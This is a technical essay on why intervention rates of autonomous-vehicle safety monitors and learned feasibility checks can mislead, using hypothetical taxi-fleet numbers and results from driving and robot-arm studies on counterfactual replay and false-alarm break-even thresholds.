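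A threshold sweep cannot reveal a hazard that is absent from the test scenarios. Marques and colleagues drew their scenarios from three families: hard braking ahead, pedestrians on the road, and walls. A monitor that failed to recognise cyclists at dusk could still have a perfect curve on those scenarios. Lowering the threshold also doesn't help if the monitor never scores the hazard. Hiratsuka and colleagues had narrowed the strip to reduce false braking, and half of the 12 collisions left in their first set of runs involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the strip too late or not at all.

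## How a learned feasibility check can distort the rate

Before the hypothetical taxi pulls out to pass the delivery van, its software has to decide whether the planned path is drivable. A feasibility check covers up to three questions: whether the car can turn, brake and accelerate as the plan requires, whether the space along the path will be free, and whether a fallback would still work if the car abandoned the plan halfway. Each rejected plan adds an intervention to the log, so the check's errors directly affect the intervention rate.

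### Exact calculation and trained prediction

Some of these questions have an exact answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeaXDrive*, cap the curvature of a planned path, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn:

maximum curvature = min(0.166, 6/v²)

Here v is the speed in metres per second. The first limit is the minimum turning radius, about 6 metres, of the minivan used to collect the data. The second keeps sideways acceleration below 6 metres per second squared. At 30 miles per hour the second limit applies, and the turning radius must be at least about 30 metres. Anyone who has the path and the speed can repeat the calculation.

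*PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly calculates how far a car can move sideways in one second. With sideways acceleration limited to 3 metres per second squared, a car driving straight ahead can move ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 metres. If the planned move is 3.5 metres, the software shortens it to 1.5. This corrects the plan instead of rejecting it, so a developer who counts only rejections would not record the change.

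It is harder to calculate whether the space will be free, because that depends on what other people do. In *FeasibleFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict it. They take recorded drives, place the car's outline at many positions along likely paths, and work out whether it would stay on the road and clear of everything in the recording. They repeat this with the outline enlarged by 0.5, 1 and 2 metres, which gives each position a grade from 0 (a collision or off the road) to 4. These grades are exact, because the recording shows where everyone went. On the road, the network has to predict them from what the car can currently see. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings show only how other people behaved around the path the car actually took.

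An exact check can still give the wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. If the cameras miss a cyclist, the check will accept a path that hits her, even if its geometric calculation is perfect.

### Ten thousand plans

Suppose the taxi's planner produces 10,000 plans, of which 100 are unsafe. The developer first uses an exact check with a cautious margin, then replaces it with a learned check.

| Check | Unsafe plans rejected | Safe plans rejected | Intervention rate | Unsafe plans passed |
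|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with a cautious margin | 100 | 200 | 3% | 0 |
| Learned | 60 | 40 | 1% | 40 |

The intervention rate falls by two thirds even though the planner has not changed. Of the 200 interventions that disappear, 160 were false alarms that passengers will be glad to avoid, but the other 40 had stopped unsafe plans.

A developer who reviews only the interventions will wrongly conclude that the learned check is more accurate, because 60% of the plans it rejected were unsafe, compared with a third under the exact check. The learned check also passed 40 unsafe plans, but these are among the 9,900 passed plans that nobody had a reason to review.

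Rejecting more safe plans raises the rate again and can hide the unsafe plans the check misses. A learned check that caught the same 60 unsafe plans but rejected 240 safe ones would have a 3% rate, the same as the first check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* gives some idea of how much false rejections can vary. In runs without injected faults, the monitor's false-rejection rate rose from 1% when it predicted one step ahead to 11% at six steps, then dropped to 2% at eight. The results could come from as few as six runs per setting, so the pattern may be partly luck.

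Learned checks may err towards passing unsafe plans because a network has far more examples of progress than of collisions to learn from. Almost any two plans differ in how far they get the car, but very few recorded plans end in a collision. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that a learned ranking of plans could favour progress at the expense of safety. They now use the ranking to choose a faster plan only if that plan is predicted to be at least as safe as the one closest to human driving.

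### When the planner trains against the check

Developers often also use a check's score to train the planner. The planner then learns to produce plans that pass, including unsafe plans that the check wrongly accepts.

In the taxi example, suppose that training replaces the 40 safe plans the learned check used to reject with other safe plans that pass. It also replaces the 60 rejected unsafe plans with 30 safe plans that pass and 30 unsafe ones that the check wrongly accepts. The check now rejects nothing, so the intervention rate is zero. The planner has improved, producing 70 unsafe plans instead of 100, but the taxi now carries out all 70, up from 40 before training.

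Wang and colleagues measured a related effect in a driving planner. They first trained it to imitate human driving, then used reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries many paths and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward was the score from NAVSIM, a public benchmark that covers collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress. For the last row below, they added a penalty for breaking the curvature limit.

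| Training | Benchmark score | Plans over the curvature limit | Plans leaving the drivable area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 88.75 | 0.88% | 2.54% |
| Then benchmark score as reward | 90.56 | 5.79% | 1.72% |
| Then score plus curvature penalty | 90.00 | 2.40% | 1.69% |

Training on the score alone made the planner better at staying on the road, which the benchmark measures, but the share of plans over the curvature limit rose more than sixfold, from about 110 to 700 in a test set of roughly 12,100. Even with the penalty, the share was almost three times its level after imitation. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in another planner, ReCogDrive, whose violations rose from 8.05% to 15.5% after similar training, even though its published comfort score was a perfect 100. Neither planner had an on-board check that triggered interventions. But if a company had used the benchmark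 score as its check, its rejection rate would probably have fallen while the number of undrivable curves grew.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested planners trained in this way by letting them control the car. A reward based on the planned trajectory produced the best score when plans were evaluated without being driven, but only a 78.1% success rate in driving. Replacing it with a reward based on how the car carried out the plan raised success to 94.4%. The trajectory reward could miss changes in speed. Making the first part of a recorded human path 1 metre per second faster changed the score by less than 0.001 on average. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem with a score that covers the path only at three and five seconds ahead. A planner trained on it could stray between those points, so the training version also scores the path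 at one, two and four seconds.

Ordinary testing may not reveal these errors. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot control, a learned scorer for a drawer task was 88% accurate on data held back from training, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward on paths the planner proposed. Another scorer's correlation with the truth was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A developer who tests a check on plans unlike those the planner proposes could therefore reject a useful check or accept a useless one.

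Optimising against a learned scorer can sometimes help. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, searched for the paths that a learned scorer rated highest and improved the benchmark results of seven driving planners. One benchmark let the planner drive in simulation, which is better evidence than a score for paths alone. But these are still benchmark results, and Wang and colleagues' planner improved on a benchmark while its curvature got worse.

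### Unfamiliar scenes

A check adds the most protection when its errors are independent of the planner's. That is unlikely if both learned from the same recordings, and less likely still if they share a component. *FeasibleFlow* uses its predicted map of free space both to help generate paths and to evaluate them. If the network misclassifies a trailer's overhanging load as empty space, the planner may steer into it and the evaluation may rate that path as feasible.

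Suppose that 100 of the taxi's 10,000 scenes are unfamiliar. These scenes produce 20 of the 100 unsafe plans, and the learned check misses 18 of those 20. In the 9,900 familiar scenes, it misses 22 of the other 80, so the total is still 40 misses. The check also rejects one safe plan in the unfamiliar scenes and 39 in the familiar ones.

The company then expands into a district where 1,000 scenes in every 10,000 are unfamiliar. If the error rates in each kind of scene stay the same, the intervention rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%, but the number of unsafe plans the check passes rises from 40 to about 200. Someone watching the rate might attribute its small increase to heavier traffic.

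The chance that the driving policy and its safety monitor fail together therefore has to be estimated directly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a single failure rate for the two combined. In its model, a rate of 10⁻⁵ in hazardous states gives a probability above 3% of an accident within 9,100 hours of operation. At 10⁻⁶, the probability is well below 1%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a tenfold error in the combined rate clearly matters. An intervention count cannot correct that error, because no intervention occurs when both fail.

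### What one fallback rate can hide

A vehicle may use its fallback because no safe action exists, or because its software failed to find one. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in simulated adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. Every tenth of a second, a trained policy proposes how hard to accelerate or brake. A filter predicts the result and, if necessary, changes the command as little as possible to keep the gap above 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. If the filter finds no acceptable command, the car uses its fallback, which is to brake as hard as the system allows.

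In 180 drives of 500 steps each, one version of the filter used this fallback on 1,224 of 90,000 steps, or 1.36%. Zhou and colleagues then used an exact test to check whether an acceptable command existed on each of those steps. Braking harder makes every one of the filter's constraints easier to satisfy, so if maximum braking fails, every other command will too. Maximum braking failed on 812 steps. On the other 412, an acceptable command existed, but the solver, the numerical routine that searches for one, did not find it.

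They repeated the test with an adaptive version, which adjusts its safety margin as it drives.

| Filter | Fallback steps | No feasible action | Solver failure | Fallback steps with too short a gap | Drives safe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the prediction model | 1,224 | 812 | 412 | 439 | 149 of 180 |
| Adaptive | 1,241 | 808 | 433 | 276 | 161 of 180 |

A drive counts as "safe" here if the gap never became too short, which is a much stricter standard than avoiding a collision. No action was feasible at any of the 439 steps where the gap was too short. A more reliable solver could therefore cut the first filter's fallback rate by a third, to 0.90%, without fixing any of those steps. The adaptive filter used the fallback slightly more often but kept more drives safe.

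A larger comparison of 2,400 drives per method gave similar results. The filter with the lowest fallback rate, 0.60%, kept 74.4% of drives safe, while one with a rate of 0.73% kept 99.0% safe. With no filter, there were no fallbacks, and 904 drives ended in a collision. The intervention count also depends on whether it includes corrections. The adaptive filter changed the policy's command on 6.63% of steps but used maximum braking on only 0.95%.

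The filter in this study calculates its limits from models of the car, so the results don't show how often a learned check is wrong. A learned check would make the causes harder to separate, because a bad score could mean that no safe action exists, that the scene is unfamiliar, or that the network has made a mistake. The exact test is also easy here because the car only accelerates and brakes. If the car could also steer, trying one extreme command would no longer show whether a safe action exists.

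The 812 steps also show that a fallback may fail the check that triggered it. *AutoAgent0* uses emergency braking when no plan passes the check, but the braking does not have to pass it either, so it lacks the assurance of a verified plan. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) instead assumes that engineers have verified a braking manoeuvre in advance for every state the robot may enter. Its design has four responses (stopping, backing up, planning again and calling a person) and records how often the robot reaches each. An assessor would learn far more from separate counts like these than from one total, especially alongside the collision rate, which the study also requires.

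### Encounters labelled "infeasible"

A feasibility judgement can also remove a failure from the record after the event, or keep a hard case out of a test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades test cases by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. When another car cuts in, for example, it compares the required braking with that of human drivers in recorded cut-ins. It labels a case "infeasible" if the car would need to brake harder than any human driver in the data, and draws test cases only from the low, medium and high risk levels.

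This is reasonable for a test of basic competence, since examiners learn nothing from a test that no car can pass. Autoware, the open-source system that Liu and colleagues tested, still failed 8 of 14 competencies. They also estimate a crash rate over whole simulated trips, so their assessment does not depend only on the selected cases.

In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues use a model of a careful driver to decide which collisions are avoidable. After noticing a danger, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force. When the car is travelling at 20 km/h and an oncoming car begins a U-turn at 10 km/h, a collision counts as avoidable if the turn starts 16 metres away but unavoidable if it starts 15 metres away.

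The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions depends heavily on the driver model. The car travels 6.4 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking begins. An automated system that reacted in half a second would start braking 3.6 metres earlier, enough to avoid some collisions classed as unavoidable. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that steering might avoid others. They chose a braking-only driver to set a minimum standard, and the systems they tested often failed to meet it, colliding in 176 of 426 simulated runs in scenarios classed as avoidable.

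The feasibility label becomes misleading when a developer uses it to exclude collisions from its failure count, because the vehicle's own driving affects which collisions are avoidable. Suppose the taxi fleet has 20 collisions in one year of simulation, and analysts label 12 unavoidable, leaving 8 failures. The next version approaches parked vans faster and has 30 collisions. Because of the extra speed, 24 of them were unavoidable by the time a pedestrian appeared, leaving 6 failures. The published failure count falls by a quarter even though collisions rise by half.

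A learned check adds another problem if it assigns the label itself, because the network that failed to find a safe maneuver during the drive may fail to find it again in the analysis. Analysts can reduce both problems by starting each assessment earlier, at the point where a careful driver would have slowed down, and by publishing the number of excluded encounters and the rule used to exclude them.

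### When a learned check is worth having

The usual argument for learned checks is speed. *A Survey on the Integration of Machine Learning with Sampling-based Motion Planning* (2022) notes that collision checking often takes more computation than any other part of planning a movement. In *Learning Motion Feasibility from Point Clouds in Cluttered Environments* (2026), a study of robots that pick up objects, a learned classifier screened 430 candidate grasps a second, whereas the exact planner checked about 1.3. Screening the candidates first made the search 9.1 times faster but lost 7.7% of the feasible grasps. The exact planner verified every grasp that passed, so a wrong approval wasted time but did not send the arm into an obstacle. *Neural Collision Clearance Estimator for Batched Motion Planning* (2019) similarly uses exact geometry to validate a path that a network has adjusted.

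The taxi company could do the same and run its exact check on the 9,900 plans that the learned one passes. This would catch the remaining 40 unsafe plans, but the two checks together would reject at least 300 plans, so the rate would rise from 1% back to 3% or more. The planner could lower the rate safely by offering several candidates for each situation, so that rejecting one did not force the taxi to use its fallback.

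Speed gives developers little reason to replace an exact calculation with a network when the calculation is already fast. Lim and colleagues' entire planning stage takes 1.1 milliseconds. In Wang and colleagues' system, mapping the distance to the road edge and correcting the path take about 20 of the 349 milliseconds needed for each plan. Developers have a better reason to use a network for predicting whether a child will step off the kerb, because no exact formula exists for that.

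Learned checks can also prevent needless stops, which carry their own risks. If one false alarm in 50 causes a rear-end collision, as in an earlier example, the 160 false alarms that the learned check avoids would have caused about three collisions. The learned check therefore reduces the total number of collisions only if fewer than about 8% of the 40 unsafe plans it passes lead to one. Weighting the collisions by severity would probably lower that threshold.

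To make this defence, a developer has to know how many unsafe plans the check passes. The developer can run the exact check on every logged plan after the cars return to the depot, when speed no longer matters, using the recorded movements of other road users instead of predictions. This would produce a table like the one for the 10,000 plans, although the outcomes of rejected plans would still be estimates.

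When only people can judge whether a plan is safe, reviewers need to check a random sample of the plans that passed the feasibility check. In the taxi example, a sample of 500 would contain two unsafe plans on average, but about one sample in eight would contain none. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to find no unsafe plans in a sample of about 3,000 to show with 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.1%.

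The developer should repeat this audit on the planner's own proposals each time it retrains the planner, and keep a second check that it never uses for training. It should also get separate results for new districts, because the grasping study found that the classifier's scores were less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. The same trigger threshold may therefore correspond to a different chance that a proposal is feasible on new streets.

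It is unclear whether any company's published safety case includes such an audit. Waymo's twelve approval criteria do not include one. Salvi and colleagues came closer in their small research safety case by testing trained monitors against known detection failures.

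## Whether interventions prevent collisions

When the hypothetical taxi brakes for the cyclist, the intervention prevents a collision only if one would have happened otherwise. Analysts call what would have happened without the intervention the counterfactual. The cyclist might have stopped, or the planner might have braked by itself a moment later. The intervention could also cause a collision, for instance if a van runs into the back of the taxi.

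Developers can run a simulated scene with and without an intervention to see whether it prevented a collision. After an intervention on a real road, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, because they can't run the scene again.

### Running the same scene twice

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A fallback layer of hand-written rules checked each planned trajectory for collisions, traffic violations and movements the car could not make. If a trajectory failed, the layer replaced it with the most similar one that passed. The researchers simulated the car on 80 hours of other recorded drives, running each drive both with and without the layer.

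| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

"Passive" means that the car drove at least 5 metres per second slower than the human had in the recording and fell behind. Vitelli and colleagues regard this as a necessary trade-off for fewer collisions. The figure for close calls probably understates the benefit. A scene counted as a close call only if there was no collision, so some prevented collisions will have become close calls. Collisions and close calls together fell by 70%.

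Without the fallback layer, the planner collided about once every 11 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres of a road user, an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision. The layer therefore had far more collisions to prevent than it would have had with a good planner. When Vitelli and colleagues tried planners trained on as little as five hours of driving, the layer still kept collisions close to zero. It presumably had to intervene more often for the worst planners. If so, the intervention rate reflected the quality of the planner but not how often the whole vehicle collided.

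They also drove the system for over 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time. That distance is too short to confirm the simulated result, because at 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles there would be an even chance of no collisions in 150 miles.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) describes a more recent filter that prevented every collision in a simulated test at a crossing without traffic lights. For each command, the filter predicts where the vehicles would end up and tests 757 possible continuations from there. It allows the command if at least one continuation avoids a collision, and otherwise uses a safe sequence that it stored earlier. The table gives results for 100 cases at each level of traffic. Its last column follows from the others, since the filter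 must have intervened in every case where it prevented a collision.

| Vehicles | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Cases with an intervention | Interventions where no collision would have followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

With five vehicles, about 60% of the cases with an intervention would have ended safely anyway. This is consistent with the guarantee in the paper's title, which limits how easily the filter can overlook a safe way out, not the share of interventions that prove needless. With the settings used here, it is almost certain that when the filter intervenes, no more than 10% of the continuations it could have sampled were safe.

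Having no collisions in 100 cases is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%. The test was also easier than real traffic in that nobody at the crossing could do anything unexpected. The vehicles followed fixed paths, and the filter could adjust the speed of all of them.

### Fewer interventions and fewer collisions

Some safeguards intervene less often and still prevent more collisions. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes one that simulates many possible futures, estimates how well the car's own driving software would perform, and takes over only if another action looks clearly safer. The paper compares it with two existing safeguards that react to the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, using worst-case assumptions about what their drivers will do. Each row of the table compares two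 sets of 15,000 short motorway drives that began in identical traffic.

| Driving software and permitted responses | Collisions, existing safeguard | Collisions, adaptive safeguard | Interventions per 1,000 km, existing | Interventions per 1,000 km, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, braking only | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Car-following, braking and lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
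| Human-like, braking and lane changes | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

In the middle row, collisions fell by 34.8%, from 66 to 43, and interventions fell by 47%. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in thirty, whereas the difference in the first row could easily be luck. The adaptive safeguard mostly changed lanes instead of braking. In the middle row, it braked hard 28 times, compared with 687 for the existing safeguard. The car's average speed rose by 5%, so the safeguard did not avoid collisions by driving more slowly.

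The driving software was the same in each comparison, so a falling intervention rate can accompany better outcomes even when the planner has not changed. Cao and colleagues also counted collisions, which is the only reason we know that outcomes improved. They ran no drives without a safeguard, so their results don't show how many collisions either safeguard prevented.

### Replaying a takeover

Counterfactual simulations of driving on public roads usually start from a disengagement. The developer loads the recording up to the moment the safety driver took over, puts the driving software in control of a simulated car, and lets it continue as if the driver had not intervened. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most widely known use of counterfactual simulation in evaluating automated driving. In 2020, Waymo published a study that simulated what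 might have happened if its safety drivers had not taken over.

A takeover made only out of caution does not add to the count of simulated collisions, so drivers have less reason to avoid taking over. But the result depends on how the simulator models other road users.

Roy-Singh and colleagues at Nuro illustrate the difficulty with a case where the automated car has right of way, but its safety driver takes over and lets another vehicle go first. In the replay, the software has the car go first. The other vehicle cannot respond because its path is fixed by the recording, so it drives into the conflict. A real driver would probably have seen the car coming and braked.

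The method replaces the recorded driver with a range of possible drivers. It identifies which road user started the conflict and when the other could first have noticed it. It then simulates many reactions, some quick and some slow, with braking suited to the kind of vehicle, and estimates the severity of each resulting crash from the impact speed. In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car. Weighting the simulated reactions by their likelihood gives a 20% chance of a collision that injures someone, a 30% chance of one that only damages property and a 50% chance of no collision. The conflict therefore counts as 0.2 of an injury collision and 0.3 of a damage collision, and the developer can add up these fractions across a fleet.

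When 250,000 miles of recordings from Nuro's test vehicles were replayed with one version of its software, the conflicts that the software started added up to 0.4 injury collisions and 1.7 damage collisions. With so few collisions, the developer could learn very little from whole counts about whether the next version was better, but a total that includes fractions of collisions can fall when a conflict becomes slightly less dangerous.

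Roy-Singh and colleagues checked the method on more than 300 reconstructed collisions and near-collisions between human drivers, and its total number of collisions was within 1% of the actual number. That is encouraging, but errors in individual cases can cancel out in a total. The check was also not fully independent, because some of the reaction times came from studies of a database that supplied part of the test cases.

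### Judging an alarm by its outcome

Carmakers face a similar problem with automatic emergency braking. They run a new version of the system on recorded drives to see where it would have braked, then have to decide which of those interventions were justified. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) identifies three meanings of a "required" intervention in earlier work. An intervention may be required because the driver would want it, the situation is dangerous by some measure, or a collision would otherwise happen. Braking during a close pass by a cyclist could be required in the first two senses but not the third.

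They chose the last meaning and turned it into a rule. From the moment of the alarm, an imaginary car follows the real car's path but keeps the acceleration the real car had when the alarm went off, as if the driver had stopped paying attention. Everyone else moves as recorded. The alarm counts as justified if the imaginary car touches the road user that set it off.

Betschinske and Peters used drone recordings of traffic to apply the rule to a simple braking system. After they removed events with incomplete or faulty data, the rule classed 36 of the remaining 204 as justified and 168 as false. Three people with a background in automotive engineering also judged the events. In 73% of cases, all three agreed on whether the alarm was justified. On average, they agreed with the rule more than with one another.

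The rule was meant to err only by counting justified alarms as false. For example, it counts an alarm as false if the car would have missed a cyclist by a few centimetres. But it can also count false alarms as justified. In 18 of the 36 cases it counted as justified, the car was still accelerating or braking only lightly, and would have avoided the collision with a change in acceleration well below 1 metre per second squared, which many drivers would have made without noticing.

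Assuming an inattentive driver makes more sense when testing a warning system for humans than when testing a driverless taxi. The taxi's planner keeps replanning, and might have corrected its own mistake a tenth of a second after the monitor intervened. A fair counterfactual would keep the planner running and switch off only the monitor. If the simulated taxi instead follows the rejected trajectory to its end, the developer will credit the monitor with preventing collisions that the planner would have avoided.

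### When intervening pays

Once a developer has estimated the counterfactuals, it can weigh the harm that interventions avert against the harm they cause. As before, p is the share of situations that need an intervention, d is the share of those that get one, and f is the false-alarm rate. Let h be the average harm that an intervention averts in a situation that needs one, and c the average harm that a needless intervention causes.

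Per situation, useful interventions avert p·d·h of harm on average and needless ones cause (1−p)·f·c. Intervening is better than never intervening when

p·d·h > (1−p)·f·c

Solving for f gives the highest false-alarm rate that the vehicle can afford:

f* = [p/(1−p)] × d × (h/c)

Both h and c have to include all the consequences of an intervention. If braking only makes the impact slower, h is the reduction in injury. If the taxi stops in a live lane after a false alarm, c includes whatever happens to it there.

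For the five-vehicle crossing, the filter passes the test if 15h exceeds 23c, meaning that a collision does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a needless slowdown. It certainly does. Ordinary streets have far fewer hazards. If only one encounter in 10,000 would have ended in a collision, and the filter kept its three-vehicle false-alarm rate of about 4%, a collision would have to be more than 400 times as harmful as a needless slowdown. Hitting a pedestrian may meet that threshold, but scraping a bumper would not.

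A vehicle can pass the test and still be unsafe. The next table covers the four vehicles from the first section, whose intervention rates had different causes. A needless intervention counts as one unit of harm and a collision as 50. Every missed hazard is assumed to cause a collision, and every useful intervention to prevent one.

| Vehicle, per 10,000 situations | Intervention rate | Harm averted | Harm caused | Net benefit of intervening | Harm that remains |
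|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.9% | 4,500 | 99 | 4,401 | 599 |
| Fewer situations need help | 1.4% | 2,250 | 100 | 2,150 | 350 |
| The monitor detects less | 1.4% | 2,250 | 99 | 2,151 | 2,849 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1.4% | 4,500 | 54 | 4,446 | 554 |

The vehicle with the worse monitor leaves eight times as much harm as the vehicle with the better planner, although their intervention rates are the same and their net benefits are almost equal. A better planner leaves the monitor less harm to prevent, so interventions bring less benefit as the vehicle gets safer. A safety case therefore needs to report the harm that remains as well as the harm averted.

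### Comparing monitors at equal false-alarm rates

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests RiskMonitor, a small network that uses a planner's internal signals to predict whether the plan will lead to a collision. One version also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the plan. The paper compares monitors at the same rate of false alarms per minute. The tests used recordings of real drives and counted a plan as a collision if it passed within a metre of another road user.

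Consecutive alarms counted as one event, and an event counted as a false alarm if no collision course appeared during it or in the next three seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, the version with positions detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. It did best or tied for best in 11 of 12 comparisons with the simpler version and a hand-written overlap check, but many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

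Passengers would not accept a false alarm every 30 seconds, or even every two minutes. The recordings totaled only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure how many hazards the monitor would catch at a tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour.

The researchers then had the monitors trigger braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that turns recorded drives into emergencies and generates new camera images as the car moves. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision for UniAD, a planner that takes camera images as input. Each column covers 1,000 runs.

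| Emergency | No monitor | Overlap check | RiskMonitor, internal signals only | RiskMonitor, with positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

This is good evidence that the alarms came early enough to be useful, at least in emergencies like these. But it doesn't address the right-hand side of the break-even test, because every NeuroNCAP scenario is an emergency and the car never drives down a quiet street where needless braking would count against it. The braking test also did not match the monitors' false-alarm rates or include a comparison with a car that stopped at the start of every run, which might avoid many of the same collisions without a monitor.

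### Good alarms that were not worth acting on

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides of the inequality with simulated robot arms. It used two models that turn camera images and a spoken-style instruction into movements, such as picking up a bowl. As the arm worked, the researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every few steps. They returned to these saved points 128,340 times to try something else.

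Whether a robot arm's failing attempt could be saved depended on the response as well as the situation. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 contained a point from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also pause, release the object if necessary and pull back before trying again. In some other tests, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

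They next asked whether it paid to stop at an alarm and start again. A reset cost one unit and a typical successful attempt a tenth of a unit. In the same set of tasks, one monitor detected 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of the 220 allowed, so each correct stop saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. A needless stop cost about 1.24 units, because the arm had to reset and begin again. About 14% of attempts failed, which gives

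f* = (0.137/0.863) × 0.88 × (0.09/1.24) ≈ 1%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so it lost more than it saved. Even a detector that recognised every failing attempt immediately would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less to avoid a net loss.

A monitor can score well on ordinary measures of quality even when the data do not show that acting on its alarms reduces losses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues paired five monitors with up to four sets of tests each, for 15 pairings, and applied five common measures of detection and timing to each pairing. The monitors passed 61 of the 75 resulting checks. None of the 15 pairings passed when the researchers compared the losses from acting on the alarms with the losses from never intervening. They present these totals as descriptive tallies because the measures are related and the test sets overlap. Failing the comparison means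 only that the data did not show a reduction in losses, and some of the estimated increases were small.

Beating random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor helps. Five of the 15 pairings beat a monitor that raised alarms at random at the same rate, but a deliberately inverted monitor, which gave its highest scores when the arm was making progress, also did.

The ordinary measures had an unfair advantage in this study because every failed attempt ran to the time limit, so an attempt's length alone was enough to identify failures perfectly. After the researchers corrected for this, one monitor's detection score dropped from 0.98 to 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5.

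Intervening can still help. One monitor saved time where about a third of attempts failed. Sending the same alarms to the recovery manoeuvre instead of a full reset also cut losses by a factor of 3 to 13. However, when the researchers chose thresholds to minimise losses, five of eight combinations of monitor and response had an intervention rate of zero in the final tests, because the available responses were not worth using.

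The numbers from the robot experiments do not carry over to driving. A failed attempt wasted a few seconds of simulated time, while a missed hazard on the road can kill someone, so h is much larger relative to c, but p is far smaller. If one situation in 100,000 needed an intervention, the monitor caught 90% of them, and a collision did 1,000 times as much harm as needless braking, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be about 0.9%. If only one situation in a million needed an intervention, it would be about 0.09%. A car's developer also has to estimate quantities that the robot researchers could measure by trying again, because a car cannot be put back where it was ten seconds ago.

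### How other road users react

Those estimates are only as good as the simulated people around the car. Different simplifications push the result in different directions:

- If nobody reacts in the run without the intervention, a cyclist who would have swerved gets hit, and the intervention appears to prevent more harm than it did.
- If nobody reacts in the run with the intervention, a following driver who would have braked hits the taxi, and the intervention appears to cause more harm than it did.
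- If following drivers always brake in time, needless interventions appear almost harmless.

The road users in *SafetyNet* could brake to avoid a collision but kept to their recorded paths. Its 95% fall in collisions may therefore leave out some rear-end crashes that the fallback layer would have caused with human drivers, who brake more slowly. In simulations by Hiratsuka and colleagues, emergency braking made rear-end crashes more common.

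A developer that doesn't know how other people would have reacted can run each replay twice, assuming first that nobody else reacts and then that everyone reacts like an alert driver. Suppose 40 of the taxi fleet's 200 interventions would have ended in a collision under the first assumption, but only 12 under the second. The company can then claim that the interventions prevented between 12 and 40 collisions, minus any they caused. If the break-even test gives the same result for both numbers, the company doesn't need a better model of human behaviour for that test.

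The mix of traffic matters as much as the reactions. Cao and colleagues filled their simulated motorway with unusually aggressive drivers to produce enough collisions to study. They then weighted each collision by the probability of its circumstances in ordinary traffic divided by their probability in the simulator. With the adaptive safeguard, the human-like software had 10.6 collisions per 1,000 kilometres in aggressive traffic and the car-following software had 6.0. After weighting, the human-like software had the lower rate, with 1.4 collisions per million kilometres compared with 2.4. Cao and colleagues attribute this reversal to the human-like software's tendency to choose emptier lanes. The weighted figures may depend heavily on a few collisions, but the reversal suggests that results in emergencies alone are a poor basis for choosing software.

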